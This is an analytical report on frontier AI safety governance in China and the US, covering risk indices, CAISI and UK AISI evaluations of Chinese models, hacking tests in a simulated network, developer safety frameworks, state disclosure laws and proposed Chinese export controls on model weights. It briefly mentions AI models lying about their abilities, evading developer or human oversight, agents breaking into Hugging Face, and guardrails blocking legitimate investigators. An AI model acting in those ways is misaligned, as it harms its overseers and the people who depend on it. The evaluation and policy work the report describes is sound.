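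Concordia's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for hacking and 17 percent for chemistry. The best score on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 25 to 40. In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the questions, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent.

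The results differed by developer, but not along national lines. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, risk in hacking, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for the American model Grok, as did biology risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

The loss-of-control figure is the least certain. Concordia uses honesty as one warning sign, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Honesty is reasonable to measure, but a model could lie in a conversation without being able to escape from a server. Public benchmarks let Concordia compare many developers' models without their permission, but only once the public can use those models.

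### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it evaluate their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the center continued to evaluate risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

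Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. The five companies do not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware describes them as all the major American frontier developers. The agreements allow evaluators to test a model before and after release. CAISI says developers frequently give evaluators versions with reduced or no safeguards. By the time the May agreements were signed, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

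The agreements also allow evaluators to work in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). These arrangements matter for nuclear or biological risks, where an evaluator may need secret information to recognize a dangerous answer and cannot safely publish the questions.

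By early August the White House had completed the framework for the separate, voluntary hacking tests under the June 2026 executive order, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the administration still had not published it. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they apply less to the rules for who sees a model and what happens after a poor result.

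For a time, the administration also asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) new models before release. It dropped that request by October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal meant that a government independent of the White House could again provide a second assessment of new models before their release.

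By November the American center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The same story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. No statute protects the center from this kind of pressure. Some lawmakers had introduced bills to give it permanent legal standing, but Congress had passed none of them when the May agreements came out.

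### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In its first large comparison, in 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also judged DeepSeek's models worse on cost, security and adoption.

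CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found the model weaker than leading American models at hacking and programming tasks but stronger than earlier open-weight models. CAISI also measured censorship, which was heavy in Chinese and relatively light in English, Spanish and Arabic. American testers therefore examined political content too, but they counted obedience to Beijing as a fault.

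On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. These are five of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
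| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a statistical method for exams. It gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts the levels into points, and every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

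CAISI's eight-month figure gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so hacking counts for a fifth of the result. The figure doesn't measure danger, because a model could fall behind in mathematics and still be good enough at hacking to cause serious damage.

UK AISI and CAISI's test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that July was a dangerous-capability evaluation in the strict sense. Moonshot had released the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, in time to warn defenders before anyone could download the weights.

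The two agencies first asked K3 to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The agencies then put K3 inside a simulated company network of about 20 computers and had it attempt an attack. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent these attempts.

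UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not contradict the PACEbench finding about firewalls. A small business with neglected software therefore has more reason to worry than a well-defended bank.

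### Disputes over the American results

DeepSeek's own figures conflict most directly with CAISI's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old when CAISI tested V4. CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks before seeing results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out configuration errors.

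This is a good defense against the charge of picking unflattering results afterwards, but it does not show that CAISI chose the right benchmarks. PortBench is CAISI's own private benchmark, so DeepSeek cannot check the questions. If CAISI published them, developers could train on the answers. An evaluator that both sides trust could inspect the questions, but none exists.

A Chinese developer could also fairly suspect that CAISI's comparison helps American companies sell their models. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competing countries, serves as American industry's main contact for testing, and helps the government track international competition. Download counts and prices, which it reports alongside hacking ability, mostly indicate market position rather than danger.

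CAISI's results give some evidence against simple bias, since an agency interested only in promoting American models would have had little reason to publish findings favorable to a Chinese one. CAISI found DeepSeek's models worse on cost in 2025, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

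The K3 comparison has a different weakness, which may make the Chinese model look less dangerous than it is. The agencies turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A weaker model that helps may be more useful to an ordinary criminal than a stronger one that refuses. K3's overall hacking score also comes from only one benchmark, and UK AISI and CAISI warn that it is less certain than the scores of other models.

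### How the two systems meet a tester's needs

| Need | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Companies may register with CAICT, whose 2025 coding tests covered models already in circulation | Five developers give CAISI voluntary access, often with reduced safeguards |
| Expertise | Spread among CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and others | CAISI, with specialists from other agencies and, at times, UK AISI |
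| Independence | CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes the AI industry | CAISI has no permanent leader, and staff report informally to the White House |
| Consequence of a bad result | CAICT can withhold a certificate | CAISI can recommend changes |

The United States has a clear advantage in access because its evaluators can find a dangerous ability while the developer still has the only copy of the model. China's current rules do not require regular attempts to make frontier models misbehave. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI, says China mainly relies on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

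Expertise is harder to compare because much of the American work is secret. Chinese researchers can design serious tests, as PACEbench and the coding evaluations show, but their methods and results are scattered among institutions with different purposes.

Neither system is very independent. CAICT keeps its results anonymous, which protects companies that its parent ministry wants to succeed. The American center was easier to trust while it published detailed evaluations, because outsiders could check its reasoning even if they distrusted its motives. When it doesn't publish them, outsiders have to trust both the center and the White House.

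Publishing test results would also be the easiest way to attach a consequence to bad ones. If CAICT named the two high-risk coding models, customers could avoid them without any change in the law. The American center could likewise name any model that a developer releases despite a bad result. Developers might then stop volunteering their models, which is the basic difficulty with relying on voluntary access.

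### The assessment of 24 countries

The weakness in testing extends well beyond China and the United States. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published an assessment of how well 24 countries, including these two, had prepared to govern frontier AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. The conference is a Chinese forum organized by the CAC, and Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the report, so it is not an outside assessment of China.

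The researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. From the answers, they placed each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D at the bottom, on each of 22 indicators. The tiers depend on specific conditions, not on a sum of points. To reach tier A for law and policy, for example, a country needs at least one qualifying AI law or rule and at least one official investigation or decision about a specific AI product. The researchers describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

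| Area | Share of ratings in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement policy (7 of 24 countries) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registration and auditing of AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border alerts and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting (6) |
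| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limits on risky deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Governments have found it easier to create offices and write standards than to test models or check what companies tell them. Fewer than 40 percent of the countries studied had stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. The researchers recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment whenever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and setting thresholds in advance. China's filing tests do not meet that recommendation.

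The World Internet Conference gives no overall scores or rankings and warns against applying the findings to other countries. Its study excludes military AI and covers laws and institutions only up to 31 August 2026. Countries differ in how much they disclose, and a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched.

That last limit matters for the United States, because its classified hacking test leaves little public evidence to count. China may benefit because one question is whether a country has "deployment approval, licensing or filing", and the CAC's system seems to qualify for a "yes" regardless of what its tests omit. The assessment is therefore better evidence of which arrangements governments have announced than of whether their testers would catch a dangerous model.

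## Company safety pledges and American disclosure laws

A test for dangerous capabilities does little good unless the developer has decided what to do about a bad result. A company safety framework is a published plan that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Developers in both countries have signed safety pledges. Three American states now also require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, while China has no such requirement.

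### How a safety framework works

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. The basic form is an "if-then commitment" to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. The paper takes the term from Karnofsky's work on AI policy. People who disagree about whether a dangerous model is two years away or twenty can still agree on such a plan.

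METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. Under this framework, a model crosses the hacking threshold if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards are only examples and may not be sufficient.

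Suppose the developer gives its model 20 of these challenges each time the effective computing power behind it doubles. The model solves 4 at one checkpoint and 9 at the next. Nine is below half, but a model that could solve half of all such challenges would still solve 9 or fewer of 20 about 41 percent of the time. A cautious developer would therefore act as if the model had crossed the threshold. It would also need its anti-theft security in place already, because a thief could copy the weights before the final test.

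The developer could then offer the model through a closed service with identity checks, or hold it back until the checks work. Publishing the weights would make the identity checks useless.

In May 2025, Anthropic similarly could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of the company's thresholds, so it launched the model with the stronger protections as a precaution.

The weakness of company safety pledges is that the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test, judges the safeguards and can rewrite the plan. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone may only fall behind. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without crossing a clear line.

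A legal duty addresses only part of this problem. A state can sue a company that breaks a law, while a company that breaks a pledge to publish a framework risks little more than embarrassment. But none of the three state laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model. California's law was already in force when Anthropic made its change, and it allows developers to weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

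### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined days before the French summit, along with Nvidia and Magic AI. That brought the total to 20.

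China's AI Safety Commitments followed on 24 December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, the industry body that works with CAICT on its tests, organized them. The 17 signatories were:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine
- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- the AI and security companies SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and 360
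- China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company

Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 the British and American testers later examined, was not on the list.

The table compares the six clauses in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with the eight in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Chinese clause | Closest Seoul clause | Main difference |
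|---|---|---|
| I. Appoint a leader and teams for safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risk through the life cycle | I, II and VI, on risk assessment, thresholds and internal responsibility | Seoul signatories must explain their thresholds and give examples of intolerable risk |
| II. Have experts attack the model before release or an update | I, on assessing risk before release and, where appropriate, during training | The Chinese clause stresses reliability in fields such as health care, finance and law |
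| III. Protect training data and users' data | None | The Chinese clause covers poisoned data, encryption and access controls |
| IV. Secure software and hardware, and prepare for incidents | III, on safeguards, including security for unreleased weights | The Chinese clause is broader, but does not mention weights |
| V. Disclose safety measures, capabilities and limitations | VII and VIII, on transparency and the role of outsiders | Seoul signatories also promise to share more with governments in confidence |
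| VI. Research the risks of agents and embodied AI, and share the findings | V, on getting better at assessing and reducing risk | The Chinese clause names particular technologies |
| None | IV. Decide in advance what to do when a model crosses a threshold | Seoul signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the threshold |

The last row matters most. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives an amateur useful help with a pathogen, and no safeguard it tries will stop this. A Seoul signatory has promised not to release the model if the risk is above the company's own threshold. A company that signed only the Chinese commitments has promised to identify the risk and work on reducing it, but it can still release the model without violating those commitments. A "baseline" could serve as a threshold, but the company does not have to say where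 the baseline is.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), by a Carnegie researcher, suggests an economic reason for the omission. Beijing wanted AI to help revive growth, and red lines might have looked like a return to its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese commitments do cover one subject that the Seoul text leaves out. Signatories promise "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", though they decide for themselves which measures are appropriate.

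An updated version of the pledge in July 2025 came closer to the Seoul text on misuse. Signatories agreed to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk settings. Five companies that had not signed in December joined. CnAISDA convened the session at the World AI Conference.

### What the signatories have done

CAICT asked the Chinese signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile best practices. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) described this follow-up as a sign of serious intent. However, a report to CAICT does not let the public check whether a company has kept its promises.

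The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a document. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. These were all three Chinese signatories and five of the other 17.

Published test results are also scarce. A Concordia survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not released the findings. A company that tests in private may be more careful than its public record suggests, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

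In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a risk management framework that Chinese developers can follow. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line covers models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on a model's release or further development. The framework has thresholds and a way to stop, which the 17 companies' commitments lack, but developers are free to ignore it.

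### Three state laws with one template

New York and Illinois closely followed *California SB 53* (2025). New York's first version differed more, but lawmakers rewrote it in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they replaced its definition of a large developer, which was based on computing power, with California's, which is based on revenue.

All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's revoked order used the same threshold. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

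The laws address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

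| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Public framework | Yes | Yes, with details of how the developer handles each subject | Yes |
| Report on each new model | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments | The same | The same |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Usually every three months | The same | The same |
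| Statement of ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| State office in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model. Another is the risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. China's filing rules exempt internal models.

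Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, although the laws protect reasonable statements made in good faith. The states also require incident reports and can seek fines. The New York law does not cover a company that only builds an app on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

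### One developer under the thresholds

Suppose a company in Boston offers its model in all three states. It used 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run, which is below the limit. It then used another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The laws count both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the limit, and the company has a frontier model.

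The company earned $430 million in 2026, and a robotics business it controls earned another $90 million. The combined $520 million makes it a large frontier developer in 2027. That year it must publish a framework for California and New York and file ownership statements in New York and Illinois. In 2028 it must also meet Illinois's framework requirement and hire an auditor. One framework could probably serve all three states, because they require it to cover the same ten subjects.

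If the robotics business had earned only $50 million, the company's report on a new model would still give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, but it would not have to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A competitor that trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations would not have to publish anything under these laws.

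California's lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Until the definitions change, the law will not cover some capable models because they were trained more efficiently.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could also cover Chinese developers, because it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state and makes no exception for foreign companies. A developer in Hangzhou that exceeded both thresholds and served customers in New York would have to provide the state with a framework that Chinese law does not require. But the state would find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no office or money in the United States.

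### Who checks the developers

Only Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied and whether its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

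The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, sets rules for the auditor's independence. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. This access is much better than relying on the company's redactions.

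But if a company follows a weak framework, an auditor has to report that it complied. If the Boston company sets its hacking threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, the audit may find nothing wrong. A separate assessment of the model itself could reveal the danger, and California took a step toward such assessments in September 2026.

That month Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Sen. McNerney's office, SB 813 creates a voluntary system, effective 1 January 2027, for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. The state will set requirements for their expertise and methods. A California State Assembly analysis called these organizations "effectively super-auditors" because they could judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. Fathom sponsored SB 813, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations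 opposed it.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 and SB 813 should make it easier to find a qualified auditor and harder for an unqualified one to win business. Neither SB 53 nor the voluntary system under SB 813 requires developers to hire an auditor.

### Federal attempts to override the states

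The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to bring AI regulation under federal control, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted. Zhang and colleagues explain that overriding state laws generally takes an act of Congress, so the order could not cancel them on its own.

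On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a plan to Congress for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the main requirements of the three state laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, and large developers would undergo annual audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposite parties, had their own draft bill, the Great American AI Act.

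A single federal law would be simpler for companies than answering to three state offices. It could also cover risks that no state is equipped to test, such as those that require classified knowledge. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that if Congress overrode state law first, it would remove working laws before their replacement was ready. The override can take effect at once, while CAISI would need years to develop ways of measuring self-improvement and loss of control.

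OpenAI's proposed evaluation would also give CAISI no power to block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later, modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

As of December 2026, no federal statute had replaced the three state laws. Each allows for a future federal standard that developers could follow instead of some or all of its requirements. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it included audits at least as strict as the state's own.

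### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its four steps are an internal safety team, internal controls on models, an external auditor, and review by an independent board committee. These resemble parts of the state laws. A meeting on 3 December, the main follow-up so far, set the deadlines at the end of December 2026 and January 2027.

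The accord calls for auditors a year earlier than Illinois does, but its terms are weaker. Its timetable sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. Illinois also specifies what the auditor must examine and requires the company to publish the findings.

A signatory that falsely claimed to have strong controls against catastrophic risk might violate the ban on misleading statements in California's SB 53, and could also face a deception case from the FTC. If a federal law overrode SB 53, companies could be free of such a ban unless Congress included a similar one.

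### Are developers in the two countries converging?

In January 2025, Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the Chinese and Seoul commitments, and argued that there was good reason to think the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. He also saw a familiar pattern in which Beijing launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first AI summit in 2023.

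Part of his forecast came true within days, when MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments. He had also hoped that Chinese companies would publish safety frameworks alongside Western ones, but none of the three Chinese signatories did. The evidence therefore supports convergence in what companies say they will do about testing, safety teams and transparency, but not in publishing test results or in setting thresholds, without which a framework cannot work.

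American practice is uneven too. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its policy became more like the Chinese commitments, which never included one. Convergence of that kind would not make anyone safer.

The laws may widen the gap between American and Chinese developers. From 2028, a large developer covered by Illinois law will have to publish its thresholds and let an outsider check whether it followed its framework. A Chinese developer that stays out of the American market will face neither requirement unless China adopts similar rules.

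Chinese regulators have turned industry pledges into rules before. According to Singer, recommendations and a pledge from the AI Industry Alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to do the same for catastrophic risk by requiring frontier developers to test for it and maintain safety frameworks. They argue that these requirements would fit China's emergency system, which already calls for prevention and early warning, so regulators would not have to present them as an American import.

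## Control over model weights and their transfer abroad

A company safety framework works only while the developer controls the model. After a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies or make users keep the safeguards. Weights also hold the results of expensive research, so a government may want to keep them from a rival country even if it thinks the model is harmless. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. Since 2022 the United States has controlled exports of the chips used to train such models, and in June 2026 it used export law against two closed American models.

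### What a copy of the weights gives away

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse some requests, uses separate software to screen what users type, and watches for abuse. Anthropic also keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Only the trained refusals are in the weights, so someone who downloads a model can run it without the screening or monitoring and can retrain it until most of the refusals are gone.

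A foreign competitor that obtains a model's weights can run and modify the model without paying to train it. It would have a harder time building a successor without the training data and training code. Most Chinese developers of open-weight models keep both private, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology.

Open weights can also help the victims of an attack. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Investigators ask many of the same questions as attackers, and a guardrail may not distinguish between them.

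### Forty proposed additions to the export catalogue

In Announcement 48, issued on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. A company may not export a prohibited technology, and it needs a licence to export a restricted one.

The two ministries have adjusted the catalogue regularly since 2001. In 2020 they added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In July 2025 they added several battery-making technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) took this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

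Officials consulted AI companies for months before the announcement. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report of 7 July, mentions possible licenses for both open and closed models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of model technology as an offense under the National Security Law. Later that month, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the talks extended to chip companies.

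Of the 40 technologies, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The AI technologies would face six bans and 17 licence requirements, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The main AI entries below follow the list in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

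| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models offered as services after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as services after training on "important data"; weights, source code and architecture of models that pass a test of computing, size or ranking |
| Agents | High-performance agents for defense, core government systems or critical infrastructure | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set levels |
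| Hacking | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, above set levels | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set levels |
| Faked media | Some systems that verify whether media are authentic | Detection systems that are at least 98% accurate; hiding information in images and video |
| Voice and language | None | Voice identification; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
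| Hardware | None | Some designs for AI and memory chips; technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

The catalogue would cover technology but not the products made with it. It is separate from China's controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

The comment period ended on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal.

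### Registration before export

One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once. Since 16 October exporters have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and this will continue until the revised catalogue takes effect. The duty extends to exports that were already under way. A company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value, among other details. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a Hong Kong financial news report, lists four situations in which a company must register:

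- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- A foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China.
- MOFCOM specifies some other case.

ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese agent startup that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a security review led by the NDRC forced the companies to undo the deal. If the draft becomes final, Beijing could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence.

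No earlier revision of the catalogue came with interim registration, and ChinaTalk thinks MOFCOM wants better data before it decides what to license. So far, the ministry has not used registration to stop two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, from releasing open models. By 22 October both had registered, published models as open source and licensed them abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. That report relies on a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, which had good reason to present the procedure as easy. Still, six days is quick for a new government procedure.

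### One open and one closed model under the draft

A model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).
- It ranks among the world's top ten.

Training on "important data" is a separate ground for control. Chinese regulators define important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times combined this ground with the two-trillion-parameter test, as if a model had to meet both to be controlled. Under that reading, a company could freely export a three-trillion-parameter model trained only on harmless web pages. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Akin and ChinaTalk all treat size as sufficient by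 itself. Their reading is safer because they went through the draft entry by entry.

The important-data entry has two exceptions. The first applies if such data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, the developer has taken security measures, the model does not reproduce the data in its answers, and the data have not substantially improved core research in the field concerned. The second applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. A developer that added a few hospital databases to trillions of words from the web might stay below 0.1 percent and still need a licence, for example if the records had substantially improved its medical research. Neither exception removes the licence requirement for a model that meets the size test.

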